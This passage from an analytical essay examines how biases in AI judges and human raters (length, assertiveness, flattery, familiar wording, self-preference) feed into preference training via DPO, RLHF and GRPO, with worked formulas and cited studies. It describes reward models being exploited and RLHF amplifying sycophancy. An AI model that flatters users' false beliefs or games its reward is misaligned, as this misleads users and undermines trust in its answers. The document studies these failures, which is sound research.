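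When the judge overlooks a fault in an answer, the policy can lose all the quality that the fault takes away. The bound still holds formally, because $b$ is the most by which the judge can overrate an answer, including by missing a fault. But $b$ is then no longer the 0.20 measured on harmless ties. Near-ties in the judge's scores are therefore more dangerous than near-ties in true quality, and a dataset of AI labels contains both.

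*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses whether a preference learned on one set of pairs carries over to others. It considers DPO with a simplified policy, in which the score difference between two answers is the sum of a quality part and a trait part. In this policy the trait has the same weight on every prompt, so whatever training does to that weight affects them all. On a tie the quality part is zero, so only the trait part is left. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study ties in more detail.

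A large neural network is more flexible and could in principle learn to favour the trait only where quality is equal. To see whether the problem persists in language models, Moya and colleagues trained one by DPO to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees had no effect on quality but were correlated with it in the training data.

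On new pairs where irrelevant details still went along with quality, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the details no longer went along with quality, and to 64% when the pattern was reversed. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, more training data from the same source reduces random error but not the error caused by a changed pattern.

The labels in this experiment were correct, so it tests whether reliance on a trait carries over, not whether a biased judge creates that reliance. Moya and colleagues also added pairs of nearly equal hotels with very different irrelevant details and chose the winners at random, which raised accuracy on the reversed pattern from 64% to 87%. They note that always labelling such ties in the same direction would instead introduce bias. A judge that consistently favours a trait labels ties this way to some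 degree.

The same analysis also partly supports the sceptic. Relying on a trait does no damage as long as the trait goes along with quality in use as it did in training. Moya and colleagues deliberately reversed that pattern, and everyday prompts may never depart from it so drastically. For instance, length may well be a useful sign of quality on a wide range of questions and fail mainly when the user wants a short answer.

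### Traits that can keep growing

Length, unlike an opening compliment, has no obvious ceiling. Suppose the reward model adds 0.20 for every 50 extra words, and padding lowers quality in proportion to the square of the length added, by 0.02 for 50 words, 0.08 for 100 and 0.32 for 200. If the reward model also subtracts this loss, the score peaks at 250 extra words, where the bonus is 1.00 and the loss is 0.50. Readers who cared only about quality would prefer the original answer to the padded one 62% of the time. The loss is two and a half times the 0.20 bonus on pairs that differ by 50 words.

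If the bias in this example is only 0.10 for every 50 words, the score peaks at 125 extra words and quality falls by 0.125, a quarter of the earlier loss. Small biases are therefore less worrying than talk of unbounded growth suggests, provided the policy starts near the ideal length and the reward model accounts for the harm padding does.

But if the reward model has never seen a badly padded answer and doesn't lower its score for padding, only the penalty limits how much longer answers get. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves its centre without changing its shape. With the bonus of 0.20 per 50 words, the average answer grows by 100 words at β = 0.1, by 200 at β = 0.05 and by 1,000 at β = 0.01. On the scale above, the harm from padding is 0.32 for 200 extra words and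 8 for 1,000. With 1,000 extra words, readers would almost always prefer the original.

The penalty works in this example because very long answers are extremely rare under a bell curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it can fail when the error in the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that huge overestimates are less rare. Some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. If the error is light-tailed, the best policy under a weaker penalty can reach arbitrarily high true quality. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which favours the sceptic, but they warn that future sources of reward may not have them.

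### From biased comparisons to sycophancy

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow a bias all the way from the labels to the policy. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Most of the mathematics applies to any trait. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. With β as used here (Shapira and colleagues use its inverse), their main theorem is

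$$P_{\pi^*}(g=1) - P_{\text{ref}}(g=1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

The left side is the change in how often the trait appears. The right side is a covariance, which is positive if the reference model's answers with the trait have a higher $e^{r/\beta}$ on average than its other answers. Whether training makes the trait more common therefore depends on what the reference model writes and how the reward model scores it.

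For a trait that is present in a share $p$ of the reference model's answers, the right side becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ for answers with and without the trait. In the 55% example at β = 0.1, $p$ is 0.2, $m_1$ is 7.4, $m_0$ is 1 and $Z$ is 2.3. The change is 45 percentage points, which takes the trait from 20% to 65%, as before. Unlike the earlier calculation, this one also works when the answers differ in quality.

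When optimization is weak, the formula for the change simplifies further to about $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it. In the same example at β = 1, this gives 0.16 × 0.20, or about 3 percentage points.

Shapira and colleagues then ask which labels create the gap. Only labels on mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other lacks it, can create it. Comparing two answers that both agree with the user may show which is better written, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting. If 20% of a model's answers have a trait, 32% of randomly drawn pairs are mixed.

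If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labeller's preferences, the mean reward gap equals the average, across mixed pairs, of the log-odds that the labeller prefers the answer with the trait. A 55% preference has log-odds of 0.20. If the fit is imperfect, a small bias may be lost. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap must still be positive when the reward model's average error on mixed pairs is small enough. When all preferences are between 10% and 90% and the average log-odds is 0.20, their theorem guarantees a positive gap only if that error is below 1.8 percentage points. The gap may still be positive with a larger error.

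The averaging also lets clear-cut pairs cancel the effect of near-ties. Suppose the answer with the trait wins 55% of the time on 95% of mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time on the rest, where it is plainly wrong. The labeller prefers the trait 52% of the time overall, but the average log-odds over all pairs are about −0.04, because the log-odds of a 1% preference are −4.6. Weak optimization would therefore make the trait slightly rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove in general that a few strong losses can outweigh many mild wins.

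However, the average covers only the answers to a single prompt. If none of that prompt's plainly wrong answers have the trait, no strong losses offset the bias unless the reward model carries over what it learned from other prompts.

Stronger optimization can also turn an increase in the trait into a decrease. Suppose every answer with the trait scores 0.2, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% are excellent and score 1. At β = 1, the share of answers with the trait rises from 20% to 23%. At β = 0.1, where optimization is stronger, the model mostly gives the excellent answers and the share falls below 1%. The bias has the most influence when the best available answers are nearly tied and only some have the trait.

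The change also shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes has almost no sycophantic answers to amplify. This is reassuring when optimization is moderate, but a trait that starts in 0.1% of answers would still reach about 5% with the 0.20 bonus at β = 0.05. If the trait is a serious error, this fiftyfold increase might matter more than a large change in style.

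### Testing the sycophancy theory

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they instructed a model to support the user in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. They scored the answers with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and this rate was similar for smaller and larger reward models.

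They next tested whether these gaps predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the scores matters, so if answers are exactly tied in quality, even a tiny bonus for a trait decides which one wins. If 20% of answers had that trait, the winner would have it 59% of the time when N is 4 and 97% when N is 16.

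As predicted, selecting from more answers made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and rarer where it had favoured correction. These answers came from a different model than the ones used to measure the reward gaps, which makes the prediction more convincing. That model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, although this comparison alone doesn't show that the reward gaps were the cause.

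The instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the style of the answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the reward gap could therefore come from a bias towards encouraging answers. This is a problem for a study of sycophancy, but it matters less to the case that traits do harm, since a wrong answer that wins because of its tone is an example of such harm. The measurements also included a few questions with no right answer, such as one about the assistant's favourite colour.

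A correct answer and a false one differ in true quality, so the experiment shows that traits can outweigh real differences. That is a stronger effect than the one in dispute, which concerns near-ties. Perhaps the reward models lacked the relevant facts and rated the two answers as equally accurate, so agreement broke the tie, as in the drug-interaction example. Shapira and colleagues did not test that explanation. Their theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, and they acknowledge that the approximations in real training could change the size of the effect.

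The reward models in these tests learned from human comparisons, not AI labels, but the theorems apply to any labeller. An AI judge that favours a trait by the same average log-odds on mixed pairs would produce the same reward gap. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or from other models, which might avoid the annotators' biases. Such feedback would help if the AI judge favours agreement less than people do.

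## Whether human raters would have made the same choices

Some people hope AI feedback will avoid human annotators' biases, while sceptics think AI judges only repeat them. Researchers can test both views by giving people and AI judges the same pairs of answers. The results differ by trait, and for assertiveness there are good figures only for people.

### Length

People and AI judges both tend to prefer longer answers, but studies disagree about which group does so more. The twelve judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues picked the longer answer 4.7 percentage points more often than the annotators did, or 6.5 points more often excluding three judges that gave few valid verdicts. The gap varied widely between judges. GPT-4o-mini exceeded the annotators by 11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, picked the longer answer about 2 points less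 often than the annotators. Some annotators also had strong preferences, with those working in Hindi choosing the longer answer as the more relevant one 85.6% of the time.

In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), by contrast, people favoured longer answers slightly more than AI judges did. *DSArena* (2026) compared users' votes with the verdicts of three AI judges on 500 pairs of data analyses. Users chose the wordier report 2.9 percentage points more often than the judges did, but the judges favoured other signs of effort more. They picked the analysis with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users, and the one with more generated files 71.7% of the time, compared with 64.9% for users. An AI judge with no particular preference for long answers may therefore still favour features similar to length.

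An older result probably overstates how much more AI judges favor length than people do. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label conversations that people had already compared. Its agreement with people was about 33 points higher when they had chosen the longer conversation than when they had chosen the shorter one. For GPT-3.5, the gap was 43 points. But such a gap can arise even when people and the judge favor length equally. Suppose each picks the longer answer on 60% of pairs, and both pick it on 45%. The judge then agrees with 75% of the human choices for the longer answer but only 62.5% of those for the shorter one. Some of the 33 points may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement.

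In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from the extra content that often comes with it. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one trait, then rewrite the result to remove that trait, and paired the two rewrites. For each trait, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. This suggests that people are better than the judges at telling padding from substance, and that a judge can match people on natural pairs but differ from them where the extra words add nothing.

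Whether people agree with an AI judge also depends on what they expect from an answer. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found that GPT-5.1 favoured longer, more formal academic advice, while Reddit users favoured shorter, more casual comments. On the Reddit data, which also covered legal advice, the judge and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Reddit votes may reward wit as much as usefulness, but the judge's choices clearly did not match those readers' tastes.

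### Assertiveness

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how an answer's tone affects whether people notice factual errors. They instructed five language models to answer in different styles, including an assertive, persuasive one and a cautious, uncertain one. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked the answers they thought contained a factual error. The researchers then checked a sample more carefully themselves.

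| Style requested | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their figures could easily be off by ten points. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither problem explains why the crowdworkers found only about one error in the assertive answers for every eleven the researchers found. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, though good answers may sound more assertive.

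No one seems to have run the same test on AI judges. An assertive tone might sway a judge that lacks the relevant facts, as it did the crowdworkers, but might not sway one that has them. The nearest evidence comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with people on 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. They used an automated method to find recurring differences between answers, then estimated how much each difference affected the verdict when length was equal. All three judges favoured answers that focused on concrete, measurable processes over answers that embraced uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. But this preference is about content, and an answer can recommend flexibility in a very assertive tone. The claim that AI judges only repeat human bias is therefore untested for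 assertiveness.

### Agreement with the user

Bharadwaj and colleagues found AI judges more biased toward flattering answers than people were. They used 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Each question had two answers, one that flattered and agreed with the user and one that was more neutral. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

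A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 100 pairs. An 80% preference implies a reward gap of 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry model, about seven times the bonus of 0.20 in the earlier examples. Even at β = 1, the best policy would raise the share of flattering answers from 20% to 50%. The result should be read with caution, though, because GPT-4o wrote the answers and was also one of the judges. All three judges also date from 2025 or earlier and have since had several successors. And the experiment tested flattery and agreement with opinions, whereas Shapira and colleagues were concerned with false beliefs.

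The same experiment included reward models, which chose the flattering answer about as often as people did. But they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Similar average rates alone therefore can't show that an AI judge would have picked the same answers as a person.

### Familiar wording

The sceptic has a stronger case on the preference for typical text, because human raters show it too. In 6,874 human-rated pairs of equally correct answers, an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival won about 59% of the time. Zhang and colleagues, who studied these pairs, attribute the preference to psychology, since familiar text is easier to read and tends to seem more truthful.

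Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the preferred answer in other datasets was the more probable one, using probabilities from five language models. The rate was 52–56% for summaries that people had compared, 56–61% for HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, and 58–60% for UltraFeedback. They discuss all of these as human preferences, but the labels in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. Its rate is close to that of HelpSteer2, so an AI judge looks about as biased toward more probable answers as people are.

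The comparison is rough because the datasets contain different prompts and answers. The rates also aren't adjusted for quality, so a typical answer may have won because it was better. A direct test would have people and a judge compare the same equally correct answers. Until someone runs that test, the strength of the preference in human ratings is a reasonable first guess for its strength in an AI judge's ratings.

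### Preferences with no clear human counterpart

Human annotators seldom judge answers they wrote themselves, but an AI judge may be comparing its own model's answer with another model's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Later evidence for this bias has been mixed.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the score each judge gave its own answers with the average score from the other judges. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, and GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. But in about a quarter of the cases where only GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer, the answers handled an inappropriate or harmful request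 differently, so some of the 12 points may reflect a preference for refusals.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten judges scored their own selections higher than other models' selections. But most of the judges also scored strong models' selections highly, and no significant self-preference remained after an adjustment for quality, though individual judges varied considerably. Self-preference therefore seems to be a problem with particular judges. It matters less in training than in ranking models because, as Saito and colleagues note, the two answers in a training pair usually come from the same model. It could still affect datasets that mix answers from several models. A judge might also favour whichever of a policy's two answers sounds more like its own writing, which would be a form of the preference for familiar text.

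Some differences between AI judges and people may be deliberate. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored compliance with harmful or inappropriate requests about 6 points less than people did. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 also favored clarifying facts and following formal processes over suggesting lawsuits or surveillance technology, by about 16 points more than Reddit users did. A developer might want both preferences. So how closely a judge matches people doesn't prove whether its choices are harmful or safe.

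### As the quality gap shrinks

Mikhailov and colleagues' figure of 68.7% for ties can be used to estimate how quickly a fixed bonus for length loses influence as the quality gap grows. If the tied answers are equally good, the figure implies a bonus of 0.79 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the longer answer is worse by 2 on the same scale, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 12% to 23%. If it is worse by 4, its chance rises only from 2% to 4%.

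The length bonus might also be larger in near-ties, because a judge that can't otherwise tell two answers apart may rely more on length. That would concentrate the bias in near-ties even further. Testing this would require varying the quality gap between answers in steps while holding their difference in length constant, and no published study appears to have done so.

The existing figures are consistent with the judges' length bias being somewhat concentrated in near-ties. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the judges favored the longer answer 4.7 points more often than the annotators did across all pairs. On pairs the annotators called ties, the judges chose the longer answer 18.7 points more often than an even split would give. But the second figure counts only pairs where the judge named a winner. If the judges also called half of the annotators' ties a tie, the average effect across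 those ties would be half as large.

*AudioJudge* (2025) reports a similar pattern for judges of spoken answers. When people had rated two answers as equal, every judge tested preferred the longer one. This had little effect on the rankings of the systems, with a correlation above 0.9, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and no particular system benefited from the bias. A preference for length cancels out in rankings if all systems produce the longer answer equally often. The small effect on rankings is less reassuring for training, where the bias affects the label on each pair whichever system wrote the longer answer.

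*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a simple way to measure bias at a gap of zero. Researchers construct pairs that should be judged ties, then take how often the judge picks the answer with the trait and subtract how often it picks the one without it. The pairs must be constructed carefully. In the paper's pairs for testing a preference for formatting, the formatted answer always came first, so a judge that only favoured the first position would also seem to favour formatting.

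That confusion could be large, because an answer's position alone often decides the verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. For many of those pairs, the judge apparently saw too little difference in content to outweigh the effect of order. A mild preference for length or tone could also decide the label in such cases.

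### One judge and a hundred raters

Even if people and AI judges had the same typical bias, their labels could affect the model trained on them differently. Suppose 100 people compare equally good answers, and each has a tilt, which is how many percentage points above or below 50% their rate of picking the longer answer is. If the tilts are independent, centre on zero and have a typical size of 10 points, they largely cancel out, and the average tilt has a typical size of 10/√100, or 1 point. If a single AI judge with a 10-point tilt labels the whole dataset, the average tilt is still 10 points.

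A bias that all the raters share doesn't cancel. If $c$ is the shared tilt, $s$ the typical size of the individual tilts around it and $n$ the number of raters, each labelling an equal share, then

$$\text{typical tilt of the dataset} = \sqrt{c^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With a shared tilt of 5 points and individual tilts of 10, a hundred raters give a dataset tilt of about 5.1 points, while a single rater from the same group gives about 11.2. Adding more raters would bring the dataset tilt closer to 5 but never below it.

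How much a crowd helps therefore depends on the trait. The preference for familiar wording and the crowdworkers' trust in assertive answers both appear in ratings pooled from many people, so a good part of each must be shared. Taste in fiction seems to vary much more from person to person. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an AI judge compared 60 pairs of stories, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from an older or simpler model. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs, while human readers' preferences varied widely.

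The judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but that can't fully explain its verdicts. The stories from two DeepSeek models barely differed in sentence length, and the judge still preferred the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs. It may have detected real quality that some readers missed. But if readers divide 60 to 40 on a story, their labels imply a small reward gap of about 0.4, while a preference of 59 to 1 implies a gap of 4.1. Replacing the readers with the judge would make a difference in taste look like a large difference in quality.

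With several AI judges, some of their biases might cancel out. For example, the opposite self-preferences of GPT-4o and GLM-4-Flash would partly offset each other. But *UDA* acknowledges that if most judges favour long answers, their consensus will too. In that case, adding judges would remove less bias than adding people with independent tastes.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge can also match people on average in one set of pairs and differ from them in another. Suppose a judge picks longer answers 10 points more often than people do on requests for advice and 10 points less often on coding questions. The differences cancel in an even mixture, but in a dataset that is 80% advice and 20% coding, the judge picks longer answers 6 points more often than people do.

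Du and colleagues focus on methods that choose which pairs to label by how informative they seem. For pairs whose answers' features differ by the same amount, the information from a label in the Bradley-Terry model is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. This product is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 when one answer wins 90% of the time. These methods can therefore favour pairs that the judge rates as close, so a check on ordinary pairs may understate the bias in the pairs they select.

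### Whether a shared bias is harmless

Saito and colleagues argue that AI feedback is meant to reproduce human feedback, so a bias toward longer answers is acceptable as long as the judge and people make the same choices, whether or not longer answers really help. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether to replace human annotators with AI judges.

Matching human raters doesn't make a judge's labels harmless. A judge that perfectly copied the crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment would also miss most of the errors in assertive answers, and a policy trained on its labels could learn to state falsehoods with confidence. Human feedback may have already had a related effect. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same level of rated quality, answers from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Cohere's Command models, which were trained on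 preference scores without RLHF. The models differed in many other ways, so Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

Human rankings can also miss the effects of a bias that the rankers share with the labelers. If the people who ranked the answers in Lee and colleagues' study trusted an assertive tone as the crowdworkers did, a policy that had become overconfident would have lost little in the rankings and might even have gained. Human rankings can show that people are about as satisfied with models trained on AI labels as with models trained on human labels. But finding the errors that both sets of labels encourage requires a check that doesn't depend on the same impressions, such as comparing each claim with a reliable source.

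## How strongly near-tie pairs move a model during training

A labelling bias on near-tied pairs can affect a model only if training on those pairs changes the model. The sceptic's third premise is that they change it very little, because clear-cut pairs move it more strongly and more consistently. The gradient of the DPO loss can be used to check this directly, because it shows how strongly each pair moves the model at every point in training.

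### The weight on a single pair

Let $d$ be the margin the policy has learned on a pair. This is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss: the lead the policy gives the chosen answer over the rejected one, measured relative to the reference model. DPO minimizes $-\log \sigma(d)$, so one step on the pair changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

$$\beta\;\sigma(-d)\;\nabla_\theta\left[\log \pi(y_w) - \log \pi(y_l)\right]$$

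The last part is the direction that makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The weight σ(−d) sets how strongly the step pushes in that direction. It equals the probability, implied by the policy's margin, that the rejected answer is better, so a pair gets little weight when the policy already confidently favors the chosen answer.

Before the first step, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin $d$ is zero and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. A pair scored 9 and 2 starts with the same weight as a pair scored 7.0 and 6.9, because the formula does not include the gap in quality between the two answers, either true or judged.

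The weights then diverge. Labels on clear-cut pairs mostly agree with one another, so the margins on those pairs grow, and a pair that reaches $d = 4$ has a weight of only 0.018. Near-ties often get contradictory labels, so each step undoes part of an earlier one. A near-tie that has reached only $d = 0.2$ still has a weight of 0.45, 25 times as large. If a fifth of the pairs were near-ties at 0.2 and the rest were clear-cut pairs at 4, the near-ties would account for 86% of the total weight.

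Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) see this as a reason to train on near-ties. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they point out that among pairs the policy ranks correctly, the weight is highest when the margin is close to zero, and they conclude that the model can learn the most from such pairs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, warn of a danger in the same formula. When the policy disagrees with a label, $d$ is negative and the weight rises above 0.5, reaching 0.88 at $d = -2$. If the policy is right and the label is wrong, the wrong label therefore moves the model more than a correct one would.

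How far a pair moves the model also depends on how much the two texts differ, and answers of equal quality can differ a great deal. The two answers about bread dough are equally good, but one is 50% longer, so a training step on that pair can change the policy's preference for length about as much as a step on a clear-cut pair with the same difference in length.

### What is left after labels cancel

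A high weight has little effect if half the labels push one way and half the other. Take a large set of similar pairs, each with an answer A that has some trait and an answer B that lacks it. Let $d$ now be the policy's margin in favour of A, and let $p$ be the share of labels that choose A. Those labels push the margin up with weight $\sigma(-d)$, and the others push it down with weight $\sigma(d)$. The average, or net push, is

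$$p\,\sigma(-d) - (1-p)\,\sigma(d) = p - \sigma(d)$$

This is the label probability minus the policy's own probability, so it falls to zero when the two match. For a clear-cut pair, A can simply be the better answer.

| Type of pair | Labels that choose A | Net push at the start | Margin at which it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, random labels | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, biased labels | 60% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
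| Tie, labels biased as in Mikhailov's study | 68.7% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Clear-cut pair | 95% | 0.45 | 2.94 |

A single near-tied pair moves the model less than a clear-cut pair does. At the start of training, a clear-cut pair's net push is 4.5 times as strong as that of a tie whose labels favour the trait 60% of the time. Randomly labelled ties have no net push, however large their weights.

The effect on the trait, though, depends on the sum of these pushes. Suppose 100,000 pairs all differ in length, and 10% of them are ties whose labels choose the longer answer 60% of the time. The ties contribute a total push towards length of 10,000 × 0.10, or 1,000. The other 90,000 pairs are clear-cut, and each pushes towards its better answer with a strength of 0.45. If the better answer is the longer one in exactly half of them, their pushes on length cancel, leaving only the ties' push towards longer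 answers.

A slight imbalance among the clear-cut pairs would match the near-ties' push of 1,000 towards length, since the longer answer would only have to be better in 51.2% of the clear-cut pairs. In real data, the longer answer is probably better more often than that. Early in training, then, most of the push towards length may come from clear-cut pairs with correct labels. This supports the sceptic's case that biased near-ties are a minor influence, but the resulting preference for length could still be harmful.

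The figure of 60% also assumes that the judge's preference decides only some of the ties. Many datasets record only the winner, so a judge that slightly preferred the longer answer on every tie would label it the winner 100% of the time. The net push would then be 0.50, more than for a clear-cut pair with 95% agreement, and no finite margin would reduce it to zero. With winner-only labels, the push depends on how reliably the bias decides ties and hardly at all on the size of the bias in points of quality. Soft labels such as those Lee and colleagues used avoid the problem because they record a slight preference as 0.51 or 0.55.

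Random label errors, unlike a bias, distort the learned preference most when one answer is clearly better. Liang and colleagues prove that if each label has a chance η of being flipped at random, the preference probability that DPO learns at its optimum changes from $P$ to $P + (1 - 2P)\eta$. With a fifth of the labels flipped, a 95% preference falls to 77%, while an exact tie stays at 50%. By contrast, a bias worth 0.41 in reward moves a tie from 50% to 60% but a 95% preference only to 96.6%. Experiments with random label errors are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a bias on near-ties.

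The same arithmetic applies to a reward model, because its loss has the same form, with the difference between the two scores in place of $d$.

### How much ties reveal about a trait

Once the policy or reward model has a good estimate of quality, it can begin to separate the trait from quality. Ties are especially informative for this. Suppose a model adds a bonus $b$ to the reward of any answer with the trait. On a pair where only one answer has it, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $b$ is the label (1 if that answer wins, 0 if it loses) minus the predicted probability $p$. The variance of that derivative is the information the pair gives about $b$:

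$$I = p(1-p)$$

Du and colleagues used the same quantity to analyze which pairs to label. It is 0.25 for a tie and 0.0475 for a pair that one answer wins 95% of the time, so a tie reveals more than five times as much about the trait's effect. This is because when one answer is plainly better, its quality nearly determines the verdict and the trait can rarely change it.

With $n$ such pairs, the standard error of the estimated bonus is $1/\sqrt{nI}$. Estimating a bonus of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.10 takes about 400 ties or about 2,100 clear-cut pairs. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so even a slight bias can be clearly detectable.

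This also affects whether clear-cut pairs will outweigh the near-ties. Suppose the judge's labels imply a bonus of 0.20 on near-ties and none on clear-cut pairs, and the model has to fit one bonus to both. The best fit is roughly the average of the two bonuses, weighted by how much information each kind of pair provides.

| Ties as a share of all pairs | Ties' share of the information | Fitted bonus |
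|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 43% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 69% | 0.14 |

Clear-cut pairs dilute the bias, but much less than in proportion to their share of the data. Even when they make up seven-eighths of the data, the fitted bonus is still over two-fifths of its value on ties. The bonus's effect on the policy then depends on β, through the factor $e^{b/\beta}$.

The calculation makes two assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes the quality of both answers is known, but a real model must learn quality and the trait together and may confuse them. It also assumes the trait gets the same bonus on every pair. A large network could instead learn to favour long answers only when nothing else separates the two answers. Clear-cut pairs would then not dilute the bonus, which would stay at the full 0.20 on ties.

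### Small gaps in reinforcement learning

The sceptic's premise fits reinforcement learning better, at least in its simplest form. The model writes several answers, and each training step raises or lowers an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four answers get rewards of 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.1, each is 0.05 from the average. If they get 2, 2, 9 and 9, each is 3.5 from the average, so the push on each answer is 70 times as strong.

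A small bias accumulates during training if it is always in the same direction. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a gap 70 times smaller needs about 70 times as many steps to change the odds by the same factor. With a penalty, a smaller gap also leads to a smaller final change, because the optimum multiplies the odds by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only 2.7, while a gap of 7 all but eliminates the lower-scoring answers. Many training runs stop well before the optimum, and a bias of 0.1 points may have changed the model little by then.

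GRPO removes most of this protection, because dividing by the spread turns both sets of rewards into −1, −1, +1 and +1.

Actual groups seldom differ only in one trait. Suppose half the answers in a group have a trait that earns a bonus of $b$, and everything else about the answers spreads their scores with a standard deviation of $s$, unrelated to the trait. After rescaling, the answers with the trait lead the others on average by

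$$\frac{b}{\sqrt{s^2 + b^2/4}}$$

For a bonus of 0.1, this gives:

| Spread from everything except the trait | Lead without rescaling | Lead with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Rescaling therefore weakens the bias on prompts where the answers differ by several points and strengthens it up to twentyfold on prompts where they are nearly tied, which is where the sceptic thinks it does least harm. But GRPO rescales by the spread in the judge's scores, which can be small even when the answers differ in quality. If the judge overlooks a serious error in one of four otherwise similar answers, GRPO still treats the group as a near-tie and fully amplifies the effect of whichever trait separates the scores.

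Rescaling also amplifies real differences. If the answers at 7.1 really are slightly better, the policy learns that faster, which is part of the method's appeal. A judge that gives only whole-number scores will often give every answer in a group the same score, leaving no difference to amplify. Fractional scores like those in Liu and colleagues' GRPO experiment seldom tie exactly, so even a preference of a few hundredths of a point can determine the direction of a training step.

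The balance may also shift during a run. As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt presumably become more alike in quality, so more groups become near-ties. Unscaled pushes would then shrink, while GRPO would keep pushing at full strength on whatever differences remained.

### Adding tied pairs to DPO

These formulas predict that ties with roughly random labels keep large weights, have almost no net push, and hold the policy near the reference model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on translation and summarization with models of 7 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards.

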